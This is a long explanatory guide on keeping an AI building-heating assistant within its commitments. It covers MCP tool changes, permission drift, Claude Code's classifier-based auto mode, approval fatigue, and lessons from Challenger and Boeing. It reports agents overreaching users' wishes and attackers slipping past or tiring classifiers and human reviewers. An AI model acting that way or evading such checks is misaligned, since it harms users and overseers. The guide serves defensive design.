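A build check can't catch later changes to a tool on someone else's server. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) compared the published versions of 8,900 servers in MCP's public registry. About 51% had changed the description, packages or address they advertised, and 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects most of these moves to be routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so the comparison can't show how the tools changed.

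*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) measured those changes in 604 releases of 39 server packages. One example is Desktop Commander, which lets a model run commands on a computer. Version 0.1.35 added an input to its command tool for choosing the shell, the program that interprets the command. The change was backward compatible because every old call still worked, but a customer's rules about safe commands may no longer hold once the model can choose a different shell.

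Of 580 backward-compatible changes, 412 widened the inputs a tool accepts. Ameur and colleagues judged that at least 76 of the 580 added or widened an input with real authority, such as one that decides where data goes. These changes came mostly from a few packages, and the sample was not random, so the study shows that silent widening happens in popular servers but not how common it is overall.

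Ameur and colleagues also examined eight products that use or scan MCP tools. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asks the user to approve a tool again when its inputs widen. For example, the code editor VS Code and users' own allow-rules in Claude Code both tie approvals to a tool's name.

A vendor can't rely on Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers to notify it when their tools change. The MCP specification only recommends that servers send a notice. Since the July revision, clients receive the notice only if they opt in (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The vendor should fetch the tool list at every build and at least daily between builds. It can then compare each tool's name, description, inputs and server address with the approved version and suspend any tool that differs.

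The number of alerts this produces depends on what counts as a change. In the sample that Ameur and colleagues studied, an alert for every change to an existing tool's definition would have gone off 2,004 times over 21 months, including 807 times for a new description or title alone. Their rule alerts only when a tool might accept something new, which reduced the total to 645. That reduction is sensible for a user with many tools, but the rule ignores descriptions, which the model reads and which can contain a planted instruction after a change. Alerting on every change produces fewer than three alerts a month per package, which an engineer can manage.

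Watching only the servers that have changed before would miss many later changes. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days. Rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti recommends rechecking whenever a description's hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) changes, and sweeping the whole registry periodically.

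These comparisons miss tools whose behavior changes while their definitions stay the same. *ProbeID* (2026) replayed recorded calls to tools on 16 servers for up to 77 days. Seven tools returned different results, although every server still reported the same version. A different result can be harmless, for example when the underlying data has changed. ProbeID's check rejected three of the seven changes. Of the four it accepted, three involved tools with only one recorded call to compare, so a vendor that copies this method should record several calls for each tool.

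### The read-only label

A vendor that reduces its alerts by ignoring tools with MCP's read-only label could miss tools that can write. The label is only a hint, and even an honest author may add a write function and forget to change it. The specification requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, part of the Model Context Protocol's official developer kit documentation, adds that clients should never decide whether to use a tool based on labels from an untrusted server.

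The designers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) discussed this problem before they introduced the labels. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, asked how a client could use a flag it can't trust. According to the MCP blog, the designers compromised by letting each client decide how much weight to give a label.

Many tools have no labels, and by default, the protocol treats an unlabelled tool as one that can write and destroy data. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) found no labels on 26.0% of 98,291 tools, but one publisher accounted for much of the labelling. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no labels on 58.8% of 2,766 tools from a random sample of servers.

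The build should stop if a tool loses its "read-only" label, because the author who removed it has probably given the tool a way to write. The vendor learns nothing new if the label stays. This check will rarely stop a build. In the releases that Ameur and colleagues studied, only two tools changed a label to a riskier value. To guarantee that a tool can't write, the vendor can give it a read-only account and test it, as in ADR 7.

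### Asking users again

Tools tend to grow as developers release new versions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the average numbers of tools and inputs per server rose across versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and deprecated another 22.1%.

Browsers deal with similar growth in extensions, the small programs that add features to them. Ameur and colleagues point out that browsers disable an extension when an update adds a permission. This is a better default than the one in MCP clients, because a user who ignores the warning loses a feature instead of granting more access. Browsers can also do this more easily, because extensions choose their permissions from a fixed list, whereas the author of an MCP tool can invent any input. However, the check does nothing about an extension that requests broad access at installation. Recent versions of Android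 partly address that problem on phones by withdrawing permissions from apps that people haven't opened for months.

Repeated questions may not restrain growth when users can simply agree. Of the 645 questions under the rule that Ameur and colleagues propose, 605 came from 15 popular third-party servers, or about two a month for each. Someone who used five of these servers would face about ten questions a month. Ameur and colleagues expect this to encourage users to approve without reading, but they did not test their rule with users. The building assistant's vendor can avoid the problem by having one engineer answer each question for all customers before the changed tool reaches them.

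### Measures to watch over time

Even if an engineer reads every alert carefully, she sees one change at a time. Three measures can show the vendor what has accumulated:

- **Unused permissions:** the number of permissions granted minus the number that the product used at least once in the past 30 days.
- **Open exceptions:** the number of signed decisions to ship despite a failed check, and the age of the oldest.
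- **Gate share:** the number of model-suggested heating changes that an operator approved, divided by all heating changes that the model caused.

The commitment requires a gate share of 100%. The vendor should count changes using the heating controllers' logs, because the apply service doesn't record changes that bypass it. An engineer can then match each change to an approval or a manual entry and investigate any that match neither.

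Suppose the vendor ships six small updates after release 4, two weeks apart. Each adds two permissions for a good reason, and a reviewer approves them. Customers gradually stop using some older features, but nobody removes those features' permissions. The first, third and fifth updates each need a temporary exception, which nobody closes.

| Version | Permissions granted | Used in past 30 days | Unused | Open exceptions | Age of oldest | Gate share |
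|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | None | 100% |
| Update 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 weeks | 100% |
| Update 4 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 6 weeks | 100% |
| Update 6 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 10 weeks | 100% |

Each comparison with the previous update shows just two new lines, but the product now has three times as many permissions as in release 4 and uses only half of them. The gate share stays at 100%, so the heating commitment still holds. But an attacker who deceives the model can now try nine permissions that no customer needs, and a later feature could combine with one of them to create a way to bypass the operator.

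Each measure can mislead. The vendor should keep the command that restores all buildings' settings, even if it goes unused for months. A low number of exceptions may mean that the team has weakened its checks. A gate share of 100% doesn't show that operators read what they approve.

### What research on architecture erosion found

Software engineers studied this kind of slow change, which they call architecture erosion, long before AI products. In *Understanding Architecture Erosion*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2021) analysed 80 posts from online developer communities, surveyed ten practitioners and interviewed four. The cause mentioned most often was inappropriate changes to the architecture, with 22 mentions, followed by flaws in the original design, with 15. Poor management, poor communication and staff turnover also came up often, and purely non-technical causes accounted for 49 of the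 127 mentions. The participants already discussed erosion online, so these counts reflect what concerned developers notice rather than how often each cause occurs.

Li and colleagues list 13 tools that developers use to detect erosion. None is presented as detecting more than symptoms, such as tangled dependencies. The building assistant's vendor faces the same limit. Its checks can detect a new network route but not the lack of discussion that led to it, though a failed build at least forces that discussion. One developer in the study said that when a team monitors its design rules, "tight scheduling does not erode the architecture", and any damage from time pressure becomes visible.

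Later reviews suggest that teams have more help finding erosion than fixing it. Ahmad, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Degradation*, reviewed 108 studies published between 1992 and 2024, including industry material, and counted 54 metrics and 31 measurement techniques. They found that most tools detect problems but rarely support continuous repair or prevention. One of the earlier reviews they summarise, a 2022 mapping study by Baabad and colleagues, classified erosion metrics and called for more research into how those metrics work.

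The vendor can have its release script remove unused permissions. When a permission has gone unused for 30 days, the script opens a task to remove it and assigns the task to the permission's owner. Two weeks later, the script deletes the permission unless the owner has given a reason to keep it. Each exception has an expiry date, after which the build fails until someone fixes the problem or signs a new decision.

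## Replacing a hard limit with approvals or automated review

Suppose the overnight trial in five office buildings goes well, and customers then want the assistant to adjust the heating at 1 a.m. if the forecast changes. Afternoon approvals can't provide that. A vendor in this position will often let the model act if a gate approves each action first, but will rarely remove the limit outright. The gate can be a person or a classifier, which is a program that sorts actions into safe and dangerous.

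The graph test shows only whether every path goes through the gate. It gives the same result whether the gate is a careful engineer, an inattentive one or another language model. To decide whether to replace a hard limit with approvals or automated review, the vendor also needs to know how often each kind of gate lets a dangerous action through. Much of the public evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which moved from human approval to a classifier during 2026.

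### Claude Code's permission history

By default, Claude Code once asked the user for approval before every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls this default safe but says it meant that users couldn't start a large task and walk away. Some users turned the checks off with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag.

Anthropic also offered a hard limit that made many permission prompts unnecessary. Inside a sandbox, a command can change files only in the project's folder and has no network access by default, so it can run without the user's approval. Anthropic says the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says the sandbox needs both restrictions, because a deceived agent could send out private files if it had network access, or escape and reach the network if it had access to every file.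 However, someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network can't run inside the sandbox.

Anthropic released auto mode, in which a classifier handles the approvals, as an optional preview on 24 March 2026. It became available to all Claude Code users on 10 July and became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August. More recent versions start in auto mode on every plan. In late October, Anthropic also began making it the default in most Claude apps.

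An action in auto mode goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules about what to allow, ask about or deny. It ignores any "allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary programs.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project's folder without review.
3. It sends most other actions to the classifier, a second language model. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the web pages or files the agent has read, so instructions planted there can't address it directly.
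4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March, reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history.

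### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern routine commands that a careful reader would approve too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users evidently push back when a question seems worth reading, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic attributes part of the difference between the two rates to approval fatigue, in which people who have to answer too many requests stop paying attention to them.

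Many users had also loosened the checks themselves. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules let any program in a language such as Python run, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. A vendor that looked only at its default settings would miss this permission drift on the customer's side.

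Independent studies have found similar habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Those who carefully reviewed the agent's code were almost as likely to do this as the others (61% compared with 67%). Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for agent use. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also did so more often than other developers, for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from volunteers, but they give little reason to expect people to be more careful when the stakes are high.

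Scrutiny can also decline with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later, and they wrote fewer comments over time. The agents' code may have improved over those months, which would justify some of the change. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

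Even an alert user can't answer some approval prompts well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough, usually because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the user can't see what the script contains.

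### What Anthropic's August tests measured

Anthropic's main experiment compared people and the classifier on the same dangerous commands. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

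The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed the same.

Adding human approval to the classifier would have helped little. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so asking a person to approve everything it passed would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, and would have required all those prompts.

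The artificial setting could have affected the result in either direction. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful, but they had no code or customers of their own to lose. An engineer looking at her company's live database might do much better than 13.6%.

People did much better in a different experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve or refuse each action blocked about 60% of the actions that overreached. But they answered only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third called for a refusal. In ordinary use of Claude Code, a dangerous command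 is rare and arrives in the middle of other work.

In a second group, a model selected which actions to refer to the user. It referred all seven actions the user hadn't requested, but participants approved 46% of them. Some approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but participants also let it read private messages and buy a lounge pass. If a classifier refers uncertain cases to a person, the vendor therefore has to test the person's answers as well as the classifier.

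Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is more realistic than the experiment but harder to interpret, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

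All this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the product and benefits when agents run for longer. It did publish the unfavourable numbers from March and hire outside testers. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, found it entirely believable that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

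Outside tests have been less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed 81.0% of dangerous actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks. The paper attributes this result to a different workload and doesn't regard it as contradicting Anthropic's 17%. In late August, a security researcher got past auto mode in most of a small number of trials (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*; Crosley, *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*).

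### Twenty dangerous actions in 10,000

Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. If a gate catches a fraction *c* of the dangerous ones, 20(1 − *c*) get through on average. The table uses the rates from Anthropic's experiment.

| Gate | Share caught | Dangerous actions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Person, average over the experiment | 13.6% | 17 |
| Person, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 19 |
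| Classifier | 89% | 2 |
| Classifier, then a person | 89.6% | 2 |
| Sound hard limit that covers all 20 | 100% | 0 |

If the classifier really replaced a tired person approving actions, it is a large improvement. It also interrupts people less. At the March rate, it would wrongly block about 40 of the 9,980 harmless actions, whereas a person approving every action would have to answer 10,000 prompts.

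Letting two of the 20 dangerous actions through is too many when a single failure is unacceptable. If the classifier's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 1 − 0.89²⁰, or about 90%. A company may accept that risk if it can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it should not if its agent can pay invoices or control a boiler.

A hard limit rules out only the actions it covers. A read-only account for the heating does not stop the assistant from emailing a tenant's details to a stranger.

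The right comparison therefore depends on what the vendor is replacing. Anthropic tested whether auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, which is a fair test if auto mode replaces that user's approvals. It wrote in March that for someone who carefully approves each action by hand, auto mode is "arguably a regression". For a vendor whose product has had no write access, the change is from zero to two, and the testers' poor performance is irrelevant.

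### Why the rates don't hold under attack

The 89% is an average over the commands in one study. An attacker tends to choose commands that the classifier handles badly, while an agent that makes a mistake does not. An attacker who finds one harmful action that the classifier allows can reuse it against every customer with the same version. The classifier's success rate against that action could be close to zero while its average remains 89%.

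Attackers can also keep trying. When the reviewers are human, an attacker can wait until they are tired or trigger extra prompts to tire them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that requests more approvals can therefore be less safe than one that requests fewer. It compares a reviewer who sees five requests with one who, on the three-hundredth, approves a malicious action out of habit.

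Anthropic's work with the safety company Apollo Research shows how much a measured failure rate depends on which attacks the defender has seen. Apollo wrote synthetic attacks and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the classifier. Across the shared attacks and a second set that Anthropic never saw, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement is useful because much of it carried over to the unfamiliar attacks. But the 7% applies only to the attacks tested, and Anthropic warns against treating it as the rate in real use. The test in which none of 720 prompt injections succeeded has a similar limit, because the testers had developed those attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

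OpenAI's Lockdown Mode avoids this problem by turning off features that lack a deterministic guarantee. Anthropic also recommends hard limits. It writes that if credentials never enter the sandbox, "they can't be exfiltrated", whatever the cause, and that a tight perimeter lets people oversee what happens inside less closely.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code makes a similar distinction between instructions and deny rules. A user can tell Claude "don't push" (don't upload code), and the classifier will block matching actions. But Claude Code may drop that message when it shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic advises anyone who wants a hard guarantee to write a deny rule. Deny rules match the wording of a command, and the documentation notes that in one configuration Claude can write commands in forms the rules don't match. Using an account without upload permission avoids this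 gap, because the upload is refused however the command is written.

### Asking fewer and better questions

A vendor that keeps human approval can improve it most easily by using hard limits to remove questions that nobody needs to answer, as Claude Code's sandbox did. The remaining questions should describe effects, because an operator can see a reason to object to "Lower the heating in Block C from 20 to 12 degrees" but not to a line of code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of each code change were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review.

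Having people approve plans is another way to ask them less often, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that they take plans more seriously. But people can still miss a dangerous step if the plan describes it in general terms, and the agent may depart from the plan. The apply service in the overnight trial avoids these problems by storing the exact settings that the operator approved.

Letting users write standing rules worked badly in Yan's experiment. Participants in a third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions at the moment of action, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. This group blocked less than the group that had to review each action. The vendor should therefore set the most important "never"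 rules itself rather than assume that customers will.

Software also shouldn't turn a run of approvals into permanent permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, concluded that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. An operator who has accepted 50 heating suggestions in a row may no longer be checking them, so if she then clicks "always allow", that is weak evidence that she wants to give permanent permission.

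### How to retire a commitment

Sometimes the vendor should give up a hard limit. This is reasonable for heating that responds to the weather at night, because an error of a degree or two in an empty office does little harm. But replacing the operator with a classifier ends the commitment, so the vendor should openly supersede the decision record rather than describe the new feature as another form of approval. The vendor can supersede the record in five steps.

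1. **Name what customers lose.** The vendor puts the old and new rules side by side in plain words. "Smarter overnight heating" doesn't tell anyone that a person used to check each setting and no longer will.

2. **Show what the replacement achieves.** Waiting for real errors would take too long. If 30 suggestions in 10,000 are dangerous, five buildings would produce only one or two in 90 nights. The vendor should plant bad settings and count how many the classifier stops. If it stops 300 out of 300, the vendor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of errors like those. A separate test should pay someone to try to defeat it.

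3. **Stage the release.** Customers who ask for the feature get it first, in buildings where an error is harmless. Anthropic did this reasonably well, with more than four months between the optional preview and the first change of default, and a further delay for large organisations. The extension to other Claude apps is harder to assess, because Anthropic notes that the data it published in August are specifically for Claude Code.

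4. **Set a condition for reversal.** The vendor decides in advance which result would bring back the old limit and who will act on it. Anthropic's August announcement has no such condition, although users can switch back themselves and Claude Code returns to prompts after repeated blocks. A change to the classifier should also trigger a new test. Anthropic's March figures came from a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Sonnet 5.

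5. **Tell users before the change, and let them refuse it.** Claude Code shows a notice the first time it starts in auto mode by default. People who had chosen another default keep it unless they agree to switch, and administrators can turn auto mode off. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode.

The vendor should also keep a looser hard limit in place of the one it gives up. The apply service can refuse any overnight setting more than two degrees from the one the operator approved that afternoon. The classifier then only has to judge whether a small change makes sense. Because the limit doesn't depend on any model's judgement, an error the classifier misses can only make the building slightly too warm or too cold.

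The vendor's notice to customers could read as follows.

> From 1 March 2027, you can turn on overnight heating adjustment, which lets our assistant change your heating between midnight and 6 a.m. without an operator's approval. Until now, an operator had to approve the exact setting first. A second AI model, not a person, will check each change. It stopped 297 of the 300 bad settings we planted to test it, so it will sometimes miss one. Separate software, which contains no AI model, prevents any change of more than two degrees from the setting your operator last approved. Every month we will plant another 100 bad settings in a test building. If the second model misses more than three, or if any customer's setting moves by more than two degrees, we will return every building to operator approval the same day and tell you why. The feature is off unless you turn it on, and we ask you not to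 use it in homes, hospitals or care homes.

The sentence "No person does" may lose the vendor some sales. But a customer who has told tenants that a caretaker approves every change needs to read it before turning the feature on, because the feature will make what the customer told them false.

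## Who can refuse a feature and who can check from outside

The vendor's sales team will probably object to that notice, and whether customers receive it unchanged depends on who has final authority over it. The screening form, the failed build and the signed release decision all depend on someone being willing to refuse a feature, and everyone who can refuse works for a company that makes money by shipping features.

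### How reasonable decisions add up to unsafe ones

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. People constantly try small variations in how they work. Because managers push for efficiency and staff look for ways to save effort, the work tends to move towards the safety boundary over time.

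A well-designed system has several defences, so weakening one usually has no visible effect and nobody notices. How much risk one person can safely take also depends on what people in other departments have done to the other defences. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for cargo, passengers, schedules and docking had each made choices that saved money or time in their own area, and none of them could see how all those choices combined.

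The same could happen to the building assistant, with an operator and an engineer each relying on a defence that the other is weakening. The operator might start approving settings faster because the apply service enforces a narrow range, while the engineer widens that range because operators check every setting.

Rasmussen's evidence comes from field studies and reports on disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. It makes the mechanism believable but doesn't measure how often drift ends in harm, because studies of accidents leave out companies that faced the same pressures and had no accidents. Hindsight adds to the problem. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, a paper that applies these ideas to healthcare, observes that early warning signals seem to turn up after every major accident.

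Rasmussen's remedy is more useful to a product team than his diagram. He doubts that wider safety margins last, because people adapt and use them up, and he thinks safety campaigns work only while someone keeps up the pressure. He recommends showing people where the boundary is and letting them practise working near it. A forbidden-write test shows engineers where the boundary is, since anyone who crosses it finds out the same day.

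### What happened before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, after rubber O-ring seals failed in one of its booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that NASA managers had followed the safety rules, contrary to the accepted explanation that they had knowingly broken them under pressure to keep to the schedule. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* summarises her study, for which she used interviews and an archive of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents to reconstruct decisions about the boosters from 1977 onwards.

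Vaughan calls the pattern she found the normalization of deviance. Each time a flight came back with damaged boosters, the engineers first treated the damage as an increased risk, then analysed it, found a local cause and reclassified it as acceptable. The next damage looked less alarming because they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan thinks the signal would have been much stronger if all the changes had occurred at once.

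Before each shuttle launch, people from outside the booster group aggressively criticised its analysis, and NASA also had internal and external safety panels. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers depended on the group's own account of its boosters. They could find errors in what the group presented, but they missed the trend.

The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended waiting because of the cold. NASA managers found errors in their charts and challenged them harshly. Thiokol's managers left the conference call to talk privately, overruled their engineers, and came back and recommended flying. The people at the other two sites didn't know that the engineers still objected. One participant feared a catastrophe but said nothing, because NASA's customs limited who could speak in such a discussion.

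After the disaster, two investigators who were not engineers plotted temperature against booster damage for every launch and found a clear correlation. The engineers had the data before the launch, but nobody drew that chart in the few hours available. Vaughan argues that it makes sense to require rigorous numbers for a decision to launch, but that NASA should have accepted the intuition of the people closest to the hardware as a reason not to launch.

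The vendor can adopt that asymmetry. An engineer who proposes a feature has to show that the heating rule still holds, but a colleague needs only a specific doubt to delay the feature until someone resolves that doubt.

#### What critics say

Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds most of Vaughan's account persuasive but questions her confidence that nobody did anything wrong. Her argument often relies on people having followed the rules, and Meiksins says this "tends to assume what needs to be proven". People can also use rules as cover. He adds that Vaughan had limited access to events at Thiokol, whose engineers may have been more worried than the records show. When NASA asked for their view, they recommended against launching, which was extremely unusual, even though they lacked hard data.

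This weakens Vaughan's claim about motives more than her account of how the reviews failed. The later edition of *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015) adds a preface about a similar decision process behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. That suggests the pattern can persist after a famous disaster, though both cases come from one agency.

In *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, Dekker and Nyce (2013) argue that safety research treats accidents as failures to notice or communicate and largely ignores power. Hospitals train junior staff to question surgeons, for example, but trainee surgeons need letters of recommendation from the senior surgeons they are supposed to question. By the same reasoning, the vendor gains little by encouraging engineers to speak up if the head of product decides their promotions.

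### Boeing's delegated engineers

The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when safety reviewers work for the company they review. The FAA lets some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, make certification decisions on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 of them. According to an international panel cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers.

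Under the old system, the FAA appointed such engineers, and they dealt regularly with an FAA contact. Under the new one, Boeing appointed and managed them, and its managers stood between them and the FAA's specialists. As was partly intended, fewer questions reached the FAA. One engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that engineers in this role used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check was gone.

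In November 2016, while Boeing was certifying the MAX, it surveyed the representatives who acted for the FAA, and more than 520 took part. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 80% of that group had encountered it more than once. In addition, 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Their comments mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion about representing the FAA while also serving as Boeing's experts.

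Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97% of those surveyed understood the process for reporting undue pressure. But an employee can know where to report a manager and still be afraid to do it.

The survey measured perceptions, and the committee's report gives no comparable figures for the older system or for other manufacturers. The survey therefore can't show that Boeing's control over the representatives caused the pressure, or that pressure changed any particular decision. But the report does describe several occasions when a representative knew something important that the FAA didn't. In 2016, for example, a representative raised the concern about repeated MCAS activation, and nobody passed it to the FAA.

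Other Boeing employees could give warnings but had no power to act on them. Edward Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the MAX, wrote to the head of the 737 programme in June 2018. He said that exhausted workers were bypassing established processes and recommended pausing the production line. He waited more than five weeks for a meeting. Pierson testified that when he said the military would stop in such circumstances, the programme head replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Production continued to increase. The committee found no evidence that the problems Pierson identified contributed to either crash, so the episode doesn't show that a pause would have saved lives.

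Independence from the company doesn't remove the pressure either. In a later survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought external pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of invited staff responded, so the true share could be quite different.

### Four ways to assign the decision

A software vendor can give the power to approve or refuse a feature to four kinds of people.

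| Who decides | Main strength | Usual way it fails | Suitable decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product team | Knows the feature and can decide the same day | Judges its own work and sees only its own feature | Changes that pass the screening form |
| A security reviewer | Recognises attacks and excessive permissions | Can advise but not refuse, or ignores risks that involve no attacker | Whether credentials, sandboxes and network routes are sound |
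| An independent safety lead with a veto | Gains nothing from the release | Knows only what the team reports, or refuses too much | Anything that would break or weaken a commitment |
| An executive who grants an exception with an expiry date | Can weigh an emergency against the rest of the business | Renews the exception until it is permanent | Short departures that leave promises to customers intact |

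The building assistant's vendor needs all four. The safety lead shouldn't review routine changes, because a narrow veto used only a few times a year is easier to defend.

A safety lead's power to refuse a feature depends on reporting lines, pay and access to information. Lindqvist, the safety lead, and Ferreira, the head of engineering, both signed the decision on overnight runs. Lindqvist should report to the chief executive, not to Ferreira, and Lindqvist's bonus shouldn't depend on release dates. Any engineer should be able to contact Lindqvist without going through a manager, which Boeing's representatives often couldn't do with the FAA. Reviewers at NASA saw only what the booster group chose to present. To avoid that problem, Lindqvist should be able to run the graph test and read the heating controllers' logs without asking the product team.

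A company of 15 people can't build a separate safety department, but it could give the veto to a board member or pay an outside engineer for a day a month. Someone should also count the refusals. If Lindqvist has refused nothing in two years, the team may be bringing only sound proposals, it may have learned to avoid the review, or Lindqvist may not feel free to refuse. The count alone isn't enough to tell which.

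Executive exceptions need the tightest rules because they are the easiest to grant. Suppose the approval screen fails during a cold snap and an engineer needs to enter customers' heating settings by hand, but ADR 12 allows only the apply service to read the heating credential. The chief executive could approve a second credential for that engineer that stops working after 48 hours, so that ending the exception doesn't depend on someone remembering an expiry date in a document.

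No model uses the second credential, so the commitment to customers still holds. If an executive wants a model to change the heating without approval, even for one night, the vendor would have to replace that commitment and tell customers first, rather than make an exception.

### The case against heavy approval

The best-known evidence against approval boards comes from DORA, a research programme now at Google that surveys software professionals about how their teams work. Its 2019 report found that organisations requiring approval from an outside board or a senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be among the low performers. It found no evidence that these organisations had fewer failed changes. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, also linked external approval to slower delivery and slower recovery from failures.

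DORA's explanation is plausible. When approval takes weeks, teams save up changes and release them together, and a large release is harder to test and undo. A review board also can't understand a change as well as a colleague who works on the same code. DORA recommends that such colleagues review changes, with automated tests to catch bad ones early.

These are correlations in survey answers, and the causation could be reversed, because a company with fragile software has more reason to create a board. The bigger difficulty for safety commitments is that DORA counted a change as failed if it degraded a service and needed a fix such as a rollback, and most such failures are routine outages.

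Suppose the vendor ships 600 changes a year and 10% of them fail in this sense. Over five years, that makes 300 failures in 3,000 changes. If one additional change lets the model switch off the heating in a block of flats, the failure rate rises from 10% to 10.03%. No survey would detect that difference, or the benefit of a review that prevented the accident. A silent new permission might not be counted as a failure, because granting it doesn't degrade the service.

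This reply defends safety review against DORA's findings, but it gives no evidence that reviews work. NASA's pre-launch review was about as formal and adversarial as a review can be, yet it approved the boosters flight after flight. DORA's criticism of distant boards and Vaughan's account of NASA agree that people who see only a summary of the work are poor judges of it.

The vendor can therefore follow DORA for nearly everything it ships and add a veto for the few changes that would affect a commitment. If three of its 50 changes a month need a full analysis and each waits four days, the other 47 can still ship without delay. The vendor can measure the time lost, but it will have to judge the benefit, since a small company may never know whether its veto prevented an accident.

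### What outsiders can check

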